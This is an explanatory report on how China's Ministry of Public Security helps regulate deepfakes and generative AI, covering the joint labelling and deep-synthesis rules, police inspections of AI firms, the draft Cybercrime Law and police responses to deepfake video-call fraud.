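# China's Ministry of Public Security and the regulation of deepfakes and generative AI

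## The ministry's role and the AI rules it issued with other agencies

The Ministry of Public Security (公安部, MPS) is the central government department that directs China's police. Its work includes criminal investigation, public order and the policing of computer networks. Since the end of 2021, the ministry has co-issued five sets of rules that affect deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video of people) and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took the lead, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and industry, also signed all five.

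Within the ministry, the Cyber Security Bureau heads the network security departments of the police (网安部门), or cyber police. The Criminal Investigation Bureau directs detective work, including cases against fraud gangs. The National Anti-Fraud Center coordinates police efforts against telephone and online scams. The Third Research Institute, in Shanghai, researches network security and sells its services to other parts of the state. It tests a Shanghai district's systems under Qingpu District Government Service Center's *2025 Contract for Graded Protection Testing* (2025). Graded protection is the scheme that sorts networks into five levels of security duties. The city's party cyberspace office, which belongs to the CAC's system, also hired the institute under the Shanghai Cyberspace Affairs Commission Office's *Contract for the Protection of Key Systems at the Import Expo* (2026).

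### Who does what

Article 3 of the 2022 provisions on deep synthesis (深度合成) sets out the formal division of labour. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, which includes deepfakes and much else. Under article 3, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the CAC plans and coordinates the governance of these services nationwide. The telecoms and public security authorities supervise them "in accordance with their respective duties", which the article does not specify. The same division applies at local level.

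A table in *Research on the content safety regulation of generative artificial intelligence* (Sheng, Liu and Yao, 2026), by three researchers at the Third Research Institute, lists what each agency does about AI-generated content. The CAC coordinates, gives general guidance and reviews whether generated content is truthful and follows the approved direction. MIIT draws up industrial plans, policies and technical standards, and guides companies in complying with them. The cyber police prevent and investigate online crime, protect personal information and national security, and pursue people who use generative AI for fraud, deepfakes or false information. According to the paper, the cyber police already have the beginnings of a special procedure for such cases, with standards for securing evidence.

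Roughly, the CAC handles content, MIIT handles industry and the police handle crime. The rules also let the police inspect companies.

| Rule | Issued by the ministry with | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | CAC, MIIT, State Administration for Market Regulation | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC, MIIT | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
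| Interim measures on generative AI | CAC, MIIT, National Development and Reform Commission, Ministry of Education, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Radio and Television Administration | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling measures | CAC, MIIT, National Radio and Television Administration | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Interim measures on human-like AI interaction | CAC, MIIT, National Development and Reform Commission, State Administration for Market Regulation | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

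### Recommendation algorithms, 2021

Recommendation algorithms determine what people see in a news feed, search results or an online shop. The 2021 provisions are relevant here because their definition of such algorithms includes the "generative or synthetic" kind, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation with notes. Companies that offer recommendation services must promote "mainstream value orientations" and let users switch recommendations off. They may not generate fake news or engage in unreasonable price discrimination. If they find unlabeled AI-generated material, they must label it before letting it spread further.

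The provisions also created the algorithm filing system, which the 2022 and 2023 rules reused. Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must report the type of algorithm, its field of use and their assessment of it within ten working days of launch. The CAC's offices grant the filing, and only they can cancel it.

Later articles require providers to keep network records, cooperate with police inspections and provide "necessary" technical and data support. Where a provider breaches certain duties and no higher law sets a penalty, the police, like the other three agencies, may issue a warning or public criticism and order it to correct the breach. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they may suspend information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large internet platform.

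### Deep synthesis, 2022

The deep synthesis provisions are the most detailed of the rules on deepfakes, and the later rules rely on them.

The app's provider must first verify who its users are. Under Article 9, it can do this with a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's network identity service, which confirms a person's identity without the platform collecting the identity document. The duty covers users in general, but the article expressly bans providers only from offering publishing functions to unverified users. Chinese phone numbers are registered under real names, so even a phone number check can let investigators trace a posted video to a person.

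If the user uploads a photograph of a colleague, Article 14 requires the provider to prompt the user to inform the colleague and get their separate consent to the editing. The same duty applies to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. The article does not require the provider to check that the colleague consented, so a user who lies or clicks past the notice can still get the video.

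The provider must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand. It must also keep network logs and a library of features for recognising unlawful or "negative" content. If it finds such content, it must act against it, keep the records, and report it. In the translation that AGORA reproduces, these reports go to the telecommunications department, but in the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022), they go to the cyberspace authorities "and relevant competent departments". The police can receive reports as one of these departments, although that phrase does not name them.

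Every output must carry a hidden technical mark that does not interfere with use. Providers must also add a visible label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. This requirement covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic and cloned voices, generated or swapped faces, manipulated expressions and postures, and realistic immersive scenes. For other kinds of synthesis, providers need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18, one of the few provisions here that bind users directly, forbids any organisation or individual to delete, alter or hide the marks by technical means.

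Providers whose services can sway opinion or mobilise people, and those who provide their technical support, must file their algorithms under the 2021 system. New functions with the same ability require a security assessment, which reviews the service's risks. Tools that generate or edit faces and voices require one whether or not they have that ability, and the provider may carry out that assessment itself. App stores must check that the assessments and filings exist before listing an app.

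Article 21 names the public security authorities, alongside the cyberspace and telecoms authorities, as inspectors of deep synthesis services. Providers must supply them with technical and data support. If the inspectors find a sizeable information security risk, they can require the provider to suspend updates, new registrations or other services until it has removed the risk.

The article on liability is less detailed and refers breaches by providers to the penalties in other laws. The January 2022 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), would have let the CAC's offices impose a fine, again of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final text omits this fine. It does state that the police impose public security penalties for conduct that breaks public order law, and that crimes lead to prosecution. The provisions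 therefore add duties for companies but create no new offence for the police to charge.

### Generative AI and labels, 2023 to 2026

The CAC and its partners finished the deep synthesis provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The provisions already covered text generation, but CAC officials judged them inadequate for chatbots and published draft measures on 11 April 2023. The draft would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard that a language model may be unable to meet.

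The final version was much milder. It exempts research and internal use that does not reach the public in mainland China, a change that Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, credit to comments on the draft. It calls for "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data. PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services Take Effect* (2023) points out that the fines were also dropped. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn, criticise, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

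The inspection power covers more of the technology than it did in 2022. Article 16 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the police among the departments that manage these services. Under article 19, the responsible departments may ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how staff annotated it and how the algorithm works. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. Providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activity, after warning them, restricting them or cutting them off, and must save the records. For labels, the measures refer to the deep synthesis provisions.

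The 2025 labelling measures specify exactly where a label goes and who checks it once a file leaves the app that made it, which the earlier provisions had left open. According to the bilingual text in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a video needs a visible label on its opening frame and near the player, and an audio clip needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound cue. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a serial number for the content.

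Platforms that distribute content must then look for these marks. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If only the user declares it, the label says the content *may* be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of synthesis, the label says the content is *suspected* to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge labels or supply tools for doing so.

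One exception that matters to investigators lets a user ask for a copy without a visible label, provided the user agreement makes clear who must label it and who is responsible for its use. The provider must then keep logs of who received the copy for at least six months. Under article 12, providers are to share label information to help fight crime. Article 13 lists the police among the authorities that handle violations, again under other laws.

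Jin Bo, a deputy director of the Third Research Institute, defended the approach as a move from reviewing content after the fact to building in controls when it is made. Geopolitechs also reports that an unnamed lawyer was doubtful, because watermarks and metadata are still under development and enforcement depends on whether platforms and regulators have reliable tools for spotting synthetic content. That doubt seems justified, since a fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer adds no metadata, and the system then depends on the weakest of the three platform checks.

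The newest joint rule, on AI that imitates a human personality and maintains an emotional relationship with its user, took effect in July 2026. The ministry is one of the rule's five issuers, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026). The duties are mostly protective. In *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) highlight a ban on offering virtual intimate relationships to minors and a duty to step in when a user faces a major financial loss or threatens suicide. Providers send their security assessment reports to the provincial cyberspace office.

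### What a joint signature shows

The CAC seems to have done most of the drafting, although the police minister's name also appears on these orders. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) records that the CAC alone issued the drafts of the 2021 and 2022 rules. The CAC also issued the 2023 draft alone, and it wrote and published the draft on human-like AI, *Interim Measures for Human-like AI Interaction Services (Draft for Comment)* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). In its note on the deep synthesis draft, the CAC said that it had done the research, held the expert seminars and written the text itself.

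The final orders fit that account. The CAC's executive meeting adopted the deep synthesis provisions on 3 November 2022, and the order then records the "consent" of MIIT and the ministry. The orders of 2021 and 2023 use the same formula.

Some of the changes between the draft and final rules concern the police. In the deep synthesis draft, the articles on supervision and inspection named only the cyberspace authorities. The final text added the telecoms and public security authorities to both. The 2021 provisions had changed in the same way, which Graham Webster summed up in his notes for DigiChina as "More bureaucracies at the table". The final deep synthesis text has two other additions. It requires providers to have systems against telecoms fraud, and it lists identity card numbers and the state's network identity service as means of verification.

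The 2021 provisions already contained the wording on fraud, so the CAC may just have copied its own earlier rule. The ministry may have influenced the wording, but the published documents do not show whether it did.

The labelling measures are better evidence of a police role than the consent formula, at least of a role in enforcement. The accompanying notice lists all four agencies as having formulated the measures, and it went to provincial police departments, among others, with an instruction to carry them out.

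The signature gives the police legal standing to inspect an AI company and ask for its data, though the rules do not show how often the police use that standing. They hardly need the AI rules to act against individual users. On 14 March 2025, the day the CAC published the labelling measures and almost six months before they took effect, the Cyber Security Bureau announced eight days' detention for a user who had spread an AI-written rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses.

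### A complaint from the ministry's own institute

Several agencies supervise the same services, and Sheng and colleagues argue that too often two agencies act on the same problem or each leaves it to another. For example, a false story written by a chatbot is a content problem for the CAC and a possible offence for the cyber police. A company's use of data has to satisfy both MIIT's technical standards and the CAC's content requirements.

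They blame closed databases as well as vague mandates, and they consider the maximum administrative fine too small to deter anyone, given what misuse of the technology can earn. Each of the three agencies has built its own technical systems and guards access to its data, so warnings travel slowly between them while losses grow. Local offices also lack equipment and specialists.

The rules support the paper's claim about fines. The 2021 provisions cap fines at 100,000 yuan, and the 2022 and 2023 rules set no fines of their own, so officials have to find one in another law. The evidence for duplication and buck-passing is weaker. The paper cites no case in which two agencies punished the same conduct or each waited for the other to act, and it gives no count of such cases. It is an account of the system by insiders, who write as researchers and not on the ministry's behalf.

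Their proposal begins with a revision of the 2023 interim measures that would state each agency's task. The cyber police would investigate fraud, deepfakes and the spread of false information. The CAC would review the legality and direction of generated content, and MIIT would set technical security standards and check that companies meet their security responsibilities. A joint emergency response would start automatically above a set threshold, such as a false story reaching a certain number of people or a deepfake being used in a financial fraud. A national platform would pool the agencies' data on risks, possibly as an extension of existing police databases. The proposal also includes heavier penalties.

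They propose a coordinating office for AI governance, led by the CAC, with authority to assess risks and direct enforcement resources across departments. This is a notable concession from employees of a police institute, since it would let the rival agency decide where enforcement effort goes.

The office would have plenty to do, because the proposed division keeps the overlap the paper criticizes most. The police would still handle false information as an offence, and the CAC would still handle it as content. Companies would see a bigger change. Article 21 of the deep synthesis provisions currently lets the police inspect providers alongside the CAC and MIIT. The paper would have MIIT check whether companies meet their security responsibilities and limit the cyber police to investigating crime.

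## How the police supervise companies that offer AI services

The institute's researchers want MIIT to check on companies and the police to investigate only crime, but the Ministry of Public Security is expanding its inspections of companies. Its new rules, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bring data processing, personal information and algorithms more explicitly under police inspection, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026).

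Suppose a start-up in Beijing has built an app that copies a person's voice from a short recording and reads out any text in that voice.

### Before launch: two filings and a security assessment

A start-up deals mostly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) at first. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, describes a "dual filing" requirement under which the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

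The deep synthesis provisions also require a security assessment for a voice tool like this one. The CAC and the ministry set out the procedure in their joint rules of November 2018 for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The company can bring in an outside assessor. The assessment report must cover, among other things, how the company verifies users, what logs it keeps and how it would help the police with an investigation. The report goes to the local police and cyberspace office, so the police should have a file on the app before it launches.

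A company that skips the assessment may have its app removed from app stores. During the CAC's 2025 campaign against AI misuse, its Zhejiang office ordered stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not been assessed, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse* (2026). The Shanghai office penalised three AI applications that had launched without completing the required process. The CAC acted in both cases, although it shares responsibility for the assessment rules with the ministry.

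### Graded protection

The police play a larger part in the next step, the graded protection scheme, which article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to follow. A translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) explains that a network's level depends on the harm a successful attack would do. At level 1, an attack would harm only individuals or organisations, and not severely. At level 2, it would harm them severely or threaten social order. At level 3, it would severely threaten social order or pose some threat to national security. Levels 4 and 5 cover more serious threats of the same kinds.

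A thief who copied the app's recordings could impersonate its users, which suggests at least level 2. If the app had millions of users, there would be a case for level 3.

The company files its security level with the police, has the network tested and fixes any problems found. The law also requires it to put someone in charge of security, defend against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. These duties protect the network and the recordings on it, but they don't address whether a cloned voice deceives anybody, so an app with an excellent test result could still be very useful to fraudsters.

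The ministry's Third Research Institute led the drafting of GB/T 22239-2019, the national standard that sets out what each level requires. It also sells tests under the scheme, as it did to the Shanghai district. The standard has extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile internet, connected devices and industrial control systems, but none for AI, so the start-up's model is treated like any other part of its network.

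Companies that fail to comply face higher penalties than they did a year ago. The table compares the penalties before and after the October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. The older figures come from the Beijing police's penalty scale for network security, which also confirms that the police impose these fines.

| Situation | Until the end of 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company neglects its duties | Order to correct and warning | The same, with a possible fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan |
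| Company refuses to correct, or harm follows | 10,000–100,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Fine on the responsible manager in that case | 5,000–50,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | No separate tier | 500,000–2 million yuan |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | No separate tier | 2–10 million yuan |

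The maximum fine of 10 million yuan is mainly a concern for power grids and banks. If the start-up lost its users' recordings, it would more likely face a fine from the tier below, which has a limit of 2 million yuan.

### The inspection

Once the app is running, the police can inspect it. From November 2018 until the end of September 2026, they did so under the ministry's own inspection provisions. Morgan Lewis' *China issues new rules strengthening local authorities power* (2018) explains that these let local police inspect, on site or remotely, internet service providers and any organisation that used a network for its operations.

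Measures with 23 articles have replaced the 2018 provisions. In its announcement of the measures (2026), the ministry says the provisions needed revision because China has since passed laws on data security and personal information. The police may now inspect anyone who runs a network or processes data or personal information. They can patrol online or check in person, either routinely or in a special campaign. Only police at city level or above may organise remote tests that probe for weaknesses or simulate an attack.

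The consultation draft of the measures describes the visit in more detail, though the final text differs in places. Under the draft, a service less than a year old is a priority for inspection, so the start-up could expect early attention. Officers might begin with an online test of how well the app screens out banned content, after telling the company when the test would happen and what it would cover. For a visit, at least two officers would bring their police identification and a written notice. They could enter the offices and server rooms, question managers, copy relevant information and run technical tests. Police would visit networks at level 3 or above every year.

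The draft's checklist has eleven items. For an AI company the most relevant are:

- user registration records and logs
- graded protection
- measures against banned content
- responsibility for the security of its algorithms
- technical help to the police

If the officers find a weakness, they can press the company to fix it or send a formal warning letter (公安提示函). If the company has broken the law, they can impose a penalty, and the amount depends on the statute. For example, if a company knowingly leaves up illegal voice clones posted by its users, Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if the case is serious, and the authorities can close the app. The limit rises to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe.

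The measures partly address the complaint by the institute's researchers that agencies duplicate each other's work. Before an on-site inspection, the police must notify the CAC and the industry's regulator, and they should inspect jointly as far as possible, but this still leaves local forces a good deal of choice. The police and their staff must also keep business secrets and personal information confidential, which matters to a company whose main asset is its model.

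### What the 2025 amendment says about AI

The amendment put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks more closely and strengthening security supervision. Zhao Peng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Jin Xin that the change both encourages innovation and helps the technology fit smoothly into society (*Promoting the Healthy Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

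Article 20 changes very little for the start-up, because it sets tasks for the state and gives AI providers no duties. None of the law's penalties refer to it. The general changes to enforcement matter more. The law firm Linklaters points out that the authorities can now fine companies for various breaches as soon as they discover them, whereas before they had to wait until a company refused to correct the breach. They can also shut down mobile apps for certain violations. A new article 73 softens this a little by applying the leniency rules of China's general law on administrative penalties. A company that admits a breach early or repairs the damage can expect a lighter penalty, or sometimes none.

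The ministry's own powers grew most in dealings with foreigners. If people or organisations abroad endanger China's network security with severe consequences, the ministry and other departments can now jointly freeze their assets or impose other sanctions. The law defines cybersecurity as the stable operation of networks and the safety of their data, so this power would not clearly cover a foreign website that only produced fake voices.

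Within China, article 30 requires network operators to give the police technical support in criminal and national security investigations. When the conduct is not serious enough to be a crime, the police can also detain people for up to 15 days for supplying hacking tools or for setting up websites or chat groups for illegal purposes.

### How often the police inspect

At a press conference on 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli, the head of the ministry's Criminal Investigation Bureau, said police had inspected AI applications and services more than 600 times in the first half of the year (He Liang, *Multiple Measures against New Technology Crimes such as "AI Face-Swapping" and "Deepfakes"*, 2026). They had also taken more than 30 enforcement actions against providers, including warnings, orders to correct problems and closures. Police carried out these inspections and enforcement actions under the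 2018 provisions. They also monitored large AI models for security risks and told the operators what to fix.

If each action followed from a separate inspection, about one inspection in twenty led to a penalty or an order. The real rate could differ, because one inspection can produce several actions and some actions may have started with a complaint. The total also combines closures with warnings, so it is hard to judge how severe the police are. Still, 600 inspections in six months is a fair number, given that only 346 generative AI services had completed the CAC's filing by March 2025, although there must be many more by now.

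Jiang's figures don't identify companies, but the CAC has named several, including large ones. In April 2026 it announced that the video editor CapCut, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina AI had failed to label AI-generated content properly. According to TechNode, the CAC told its local offices to respond with measures such as interviews, warnings and orders to correct the problem. On 30 April it opened its yearly campaign against AI misuse, which the ministry helps to carry out. The CAC announced the first results on 6 July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) among the firms involved.

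In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, the authorities took down more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and closed or penalised more than 3,700 accounts. These figures are not directly comparable with the ministry's. The CAC's campaign counted products, posts and accounts, many of which a platform can delete in bulk, while the ministry counted visits to services and formal actions against providers. The figures also cover different periods, and some of the same work may appear in both sets because the ministry takes part in the campaigns.

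Jiang also said that the ministry is studying an AI security review system, meant to stop criminals from misusing AI services, and is working on security standards for AI code generation and deep synthesis images. He did not say who would have to pass a review or whether it would come before launch. If a review were required before launch, the start-up would have a third kind of approval to consider, in addition to its filings and its security assessment.

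### The draft Cybercrime Law

The ministry's most ambitious proposal is its draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which has 68 articles. It published the draft on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March (CMS, *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, 2026).

Article 4 of the draft would put the ministry in charge of preventing cybercrime and require the CAC and other departments to cooperate closely with it. This would change the arrangement under the Cybersecurity Law, in which the CAC coordinates and the police are one of several supervising agencies. The draft's definition of cybercrime is broad enough to cover a good deal of AI misuse. It includes crime that targets networks or mainly uses them and that endangers national security, public security, or people's safety and property.

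The start-up would have several new duties:

- **Unlawful content (article 40).** A provider of generative AI must detect and block the use of its service to create or spread rumours and other illegal information, or to insult or defame people.
- **Missing labels (article 41).** Online services and makers of smart devices must look for AI-generated content. If it has no label, they must add one or take action such as removing the content. The labelling measures already have platforms check for labels, but phone makers would be new to the job.
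- **Risk and reporting (article 42).** Network operators must assess the risk of cybercrime at key stages such as the launch of a new technology. AI providers must watch for users who commit crimes or mass-produce malicious code, keep the records and report to the police and other authorities.

Article 51 goes further than the current duty to help investigators. It would require network operators to provide technical interfaces and decryption for national security work, criminal investigations and preventing terrorism. The ministry would write the detailed requirements with other departments. The article mentions no court order or other outside approval.

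Under Article 25, anyone who wants to test a network at level 3 or above for weaknesses would need approval from the provincial police or cyberspace office, or authorisation from the industry's regulator or the network's operator. City authorities could approve tests of lower-level networks. Testers would also have to notify the police five working days ahead. An independent researcher who suspected that the voice app leaked recordings would therefore need permission and have to give notice before checking. The article applies to activities that "may affect network security", so it is less clear whether it would cover someone who only types in prompts to see if the app will imitate a politician.

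Under article 60, a company that neglects these duties would pay 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, and could lose its licence. The managers responsible would pay up to 200,000. The 5 million yuan maximum is fifty times the 100,000 yuan limit in the 2021 algorithm provisions, so it would largely address the institute researchers' complaint about small fines.

The ministry argues for the bill in a note attached to the draft. It says online crime has become a supply chain, with separate groups providing phone cards and accounts, technical support, a stream of victims and a way to move the money. According to the ministry, arresting people case by case after the event does not stop this crime, and the police often lack a clear legal basis for acting against the suppliers. The ministry therefore wants to intervene earlier, through administrative rules, and to make service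 providers the "first line of defence", with duties that match their size and technical ability.

This is a good argument for controls on people who sell bank accounts to fraud gangs. It is much weaker for the AI articles, because the note does not mention AI and someone who makes up a rumour with a chatbot does not need a supply chain.

Human Rights Watch wants the government to scrap the bill. It accepts that the bill deals with real crimes, including fraud and child sexual abuse material, and that many of the restrictions already exist in other laws. It mainly objects to vague offences such as "disrupting online order" and spreading false information, which would let the authorities punish legitimate speech. It also objects to requiring companies to monitor their users constantly, including for AI-generated rumours. A United Nations special rapporteur warned in 2018 that laws requiring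 proactive monitoring conflict with the right to privacy and are likely to amount to censorship before publication. Human Rights Watch also believes that forced decryption without safeguards risks mass surveillance, and that the limits on testing could turn security researchers into offenders.

The objection to monitoring seems strongest in the case of AI providers. The voice app's software cannot tell whether an accusation that a user types in is defamatory or true. A company could be fined 5 million yuan for letting too much through, but the draft has no fine for blocking too much, so a sensible company would refuse anything that looked risky. The criticism of the testing rules is fair for independent researchers, but less so for those whom a company invites in, who would only have to notify the police.

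The bill is still some way from becoming law. It had been on the legislature's yearly plans since 2021, but only as a backup project. In February 2026, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* listed it as "planned", with the State Council, China's cabinet, due to submit it to the legislature's standing committee. At the July press conference, Jiang said the police were still pushing it forward.

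## How the police act against AI fraud and forged identities

The case that made deepfake fraud famous in China began on 20 April 2023, when a man surnamed Guo received a WeChat video call from someone who looked like a friend. Guo was the legal representative of a technology company in the south-eastern city of Fuzhou. According to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023), the caller said he was bidding for a project in another city and wanted to pay 4.3 million yuan (about $612,000) through Guo's company account. He promised to send Guo the money first and showed him a screenshot of a bank transfer as proof. Guo then paid the full sum in two instalments to an account the caller had given him.

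The fraud took ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Is an "AI Fraud Wave" Really Coming?* (2023). Guo phoned the real friend, who knew nothing about it, and then called the Fuzhou police. They traced the receiving account to a bank in Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, and alerted the police there. With the bank's help, the Baotou police stopped about 3.37 million yuan, or 78% of the money. The other 931,600 yuan was already gone, and a month later the police were still trying to recover it.

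The fake face and voice won Guo's trust, but the promise to pay first was an ordinary con. Hunan Today's *"No More Bets" Is a Hit, and a New Kind of Fraud Is Spreading* (2023) describes the same con being tried on a man in Jinan. His "relative" stayed on video for only seven seconds, so the fake didn't have to be very good. The caller then blamed a bad signal, switched to text and sent two screenshots of transfers.

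Baotou's police published Guo's case on 20 May 2023. By the following Monday, a hashtag about AI scams "exploding across the country" had drawn more than 120 million views on the social network Weibo, according to Reuters' *'Deepfake' scam uncovered in China* (2023), and police in several cities issued warnings. To calm people down, the police then told Xinhua that talk of a nationwide outbreak was false and that the whole country had had fewer than ten such cases.

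An officer on the ministry's list of experts explained why there were so few such cases. The fraudster needs pictures and recordings of the person he impersonates, control of that person's WeChat account, and a good idea of how that person knows the victim. That is a lot of work for a gang that makes its money by targeting many people. Better AI has since made the fake much easier to produce, but it has helped less with taking over the account.

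### What the law requires of banks, telecoms companies and platforms

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) took effect on 1 December 2022, less than five months before Guo's call. It puts the police in charge of anti-fraud work, while each industry's regulator supervises the companies in that industry. The law doesn't mention AI, but it covers any taking of property by remote means over telecoms or computer networks, so it applies to a fraudster who uses a deepfaked face just as it does to one who only talks on the phone.

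| Companies | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Telecoms operators | Register phone users under their real names, limit the number of cards per person, recheck suspicious cards, block calls from spoofed numbers |
| Banks and payment firms | Establish who their customers are, limit the number of accounts per person, watch for suspicious transfers and delay or suspend them |
| Internet platforms | Register users under their real names, recheck and restrict suspicious accounts, pass on leads, help the police collect evidence |

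A company that neglects these duties can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, and can lose its licence. The police can punish individuals without a trial. Someone who takes part in a fraud too minor to be a crime faces 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to ten times the proceeds. People who sell or rent out their phone cards, bank accounts or online accounts face similar fines, and up to 15 days' detention in serious cases.

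The law also gives some protection to people flagged by mistake. A company that restricts a phone card or account must give the reason and explain how to appeal, and must lift the restriction if the appeal succeeds. These protections matter because so many cards and accounts are involved. By the end of 2025, the authorities had "identified and handled" nearly 200 million high-risk phone cards and more than 400 million internet accounts linked to fraud, according to China Daily's *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (2026). The article gives no number for successful appeals.

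### Warning people before they pay

Article 34 requires the police to organise a system with regulators and companies for warning likely victims and talking them out of paying. The National Anti-Fraud Center puts this article into practice through its warnings and its app, although the law does not name the centre.

At the July 2026 press conference, Jiang Guoli also described a warning model that looks for signs of newer kinds of fraud. According to He Liang's report, the signs include frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls in which the caller may be recording the person who answers, repeated retrieval of someone's face images in a short time, and video requests from abroad. The model alerts local police, who contact the person at risk. Jiang did not say which companies supply the data, though the police could hardly count video calls between private accounts without help from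 the platforms.

It's not clear that the model would have protected Guo, because a call from a friend's hijacked account does not look like a call from a stranger. The model might still have detected the fraud, but only if the fraudster left traces of calling from abroad or of collecting the friend's pictures beforehand.

Some local forces automate their warnings. China Daily (2025) reports that one police bureau's AI system has made nearly 6 million calls to people at risk. An officer there said the system had raised the bureau's success rate in dissuading victims, but gave no figure for the improvement.

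The centre's app now lets users upload a suspicious video, recording or picture and checks it for traces of AI generation. The ministry followed this in September 2026 with a separate app called "national anti-fraud AI", which the Shanghai police built under the guidance of the Criminal Investigation Bureau. According to China Daily's *China launches AI-powered app to combat telecom and online fraud* (2026), the user describes a situation, and the app assesses the risk, names the likely trick and suggests what to do. It also offers news of current scams and a searchable fraud handbook. People can use it through WeChat and Alipay as well.

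None of these announcements gives an error rate for the warning model, the detector or the new app. The omission is most serious for the detector, because if it misses a fake, a user who was rightly suspicious may decide to pay after all. The detector also works on files, so the victim of a live call would have to record it and upload the recording before sending any money. Guo would have had ten minutes to do this. The September app might have helped him more, since a request to pass 4.3 million yuan through a company account sounds suspicious whoever makes it.

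### Stopping the payment

Article 20 requires the ministry to work with other departments to set up a system for tracing, stopping and freezing fraud money quickly and returning it to its owners. Banks must cooperate when the police decide to use it. Before the law, the People's Bank of China's 2019 notice on preventing telecom and online crime already required banks and payment firms to carry out valid police requests immediately and to keep a contact and a stand-in available around the clock.

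*The Dual Logic of Emergency Payment Suspension in Telecom and Online Fraud*, a Chinese law article, describes a change in police procedure. Officers used to open a case and then freeze the account. Now they stop the payment as soon as the victim reports it, then open the case, then freeze the account. According to the article, few attempts to stop payments succeed, and their legal basis is weak because the police interfere with someone's account before formally opening an investigation. The article proposes letting the police also block the victim's own account before the money leaves. It also proposes legislation to make the stop a coercive measure in its own right, with set conditions and procedures.

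Blocking the victim's account would help people who still believe the fraudster, because warning calls tend to fail with them. It would also let the police override adults' decisions about their own money, so the conditions would need to be strict.

The ministry says that since the start of 2025, it and the central bank have stopped or frozen payments involving 217.07 billion yuan in suspected fraud funds. That total may include legitimate payments, and the ministry did not say how much went back to victims. In the Baotou case, most of the money was saved without anyone having to detect a deepfake, because Guo checked with his friend quickly, and two police forces and a bank acted fast.

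### Investigation, prosecution and the yearly campaigns

Once someone reports a fraud, the police must open and investigate a case. Under article 29, they must also find out where the fraudsters got any personal information they used and pursue the people who supplied it. The cyber police do much of this work, including through their yearly "Jingwang" (净网, clean the net) campaigns, which have focused on stolen personal data since 2020.

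The best-known figures on face-swapping come from these campaigns. In August 2023, Sun Jinfeng of the Cyber Security Bureau announced that police had solved 79 face-swap cases and arrested 515 people, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). Two months earlier, police had counted fewer than ten frauds like the Baotou case.

The two numbers probably measure different things. The 79 cases came from a campaign about personal data, so they are likely to include gangs that forged faces to pass identity checks and people who impersonated a friend on a call. The report also doesn't give a start date for the count. There were more than six suspects per case, so most cases involved groups.

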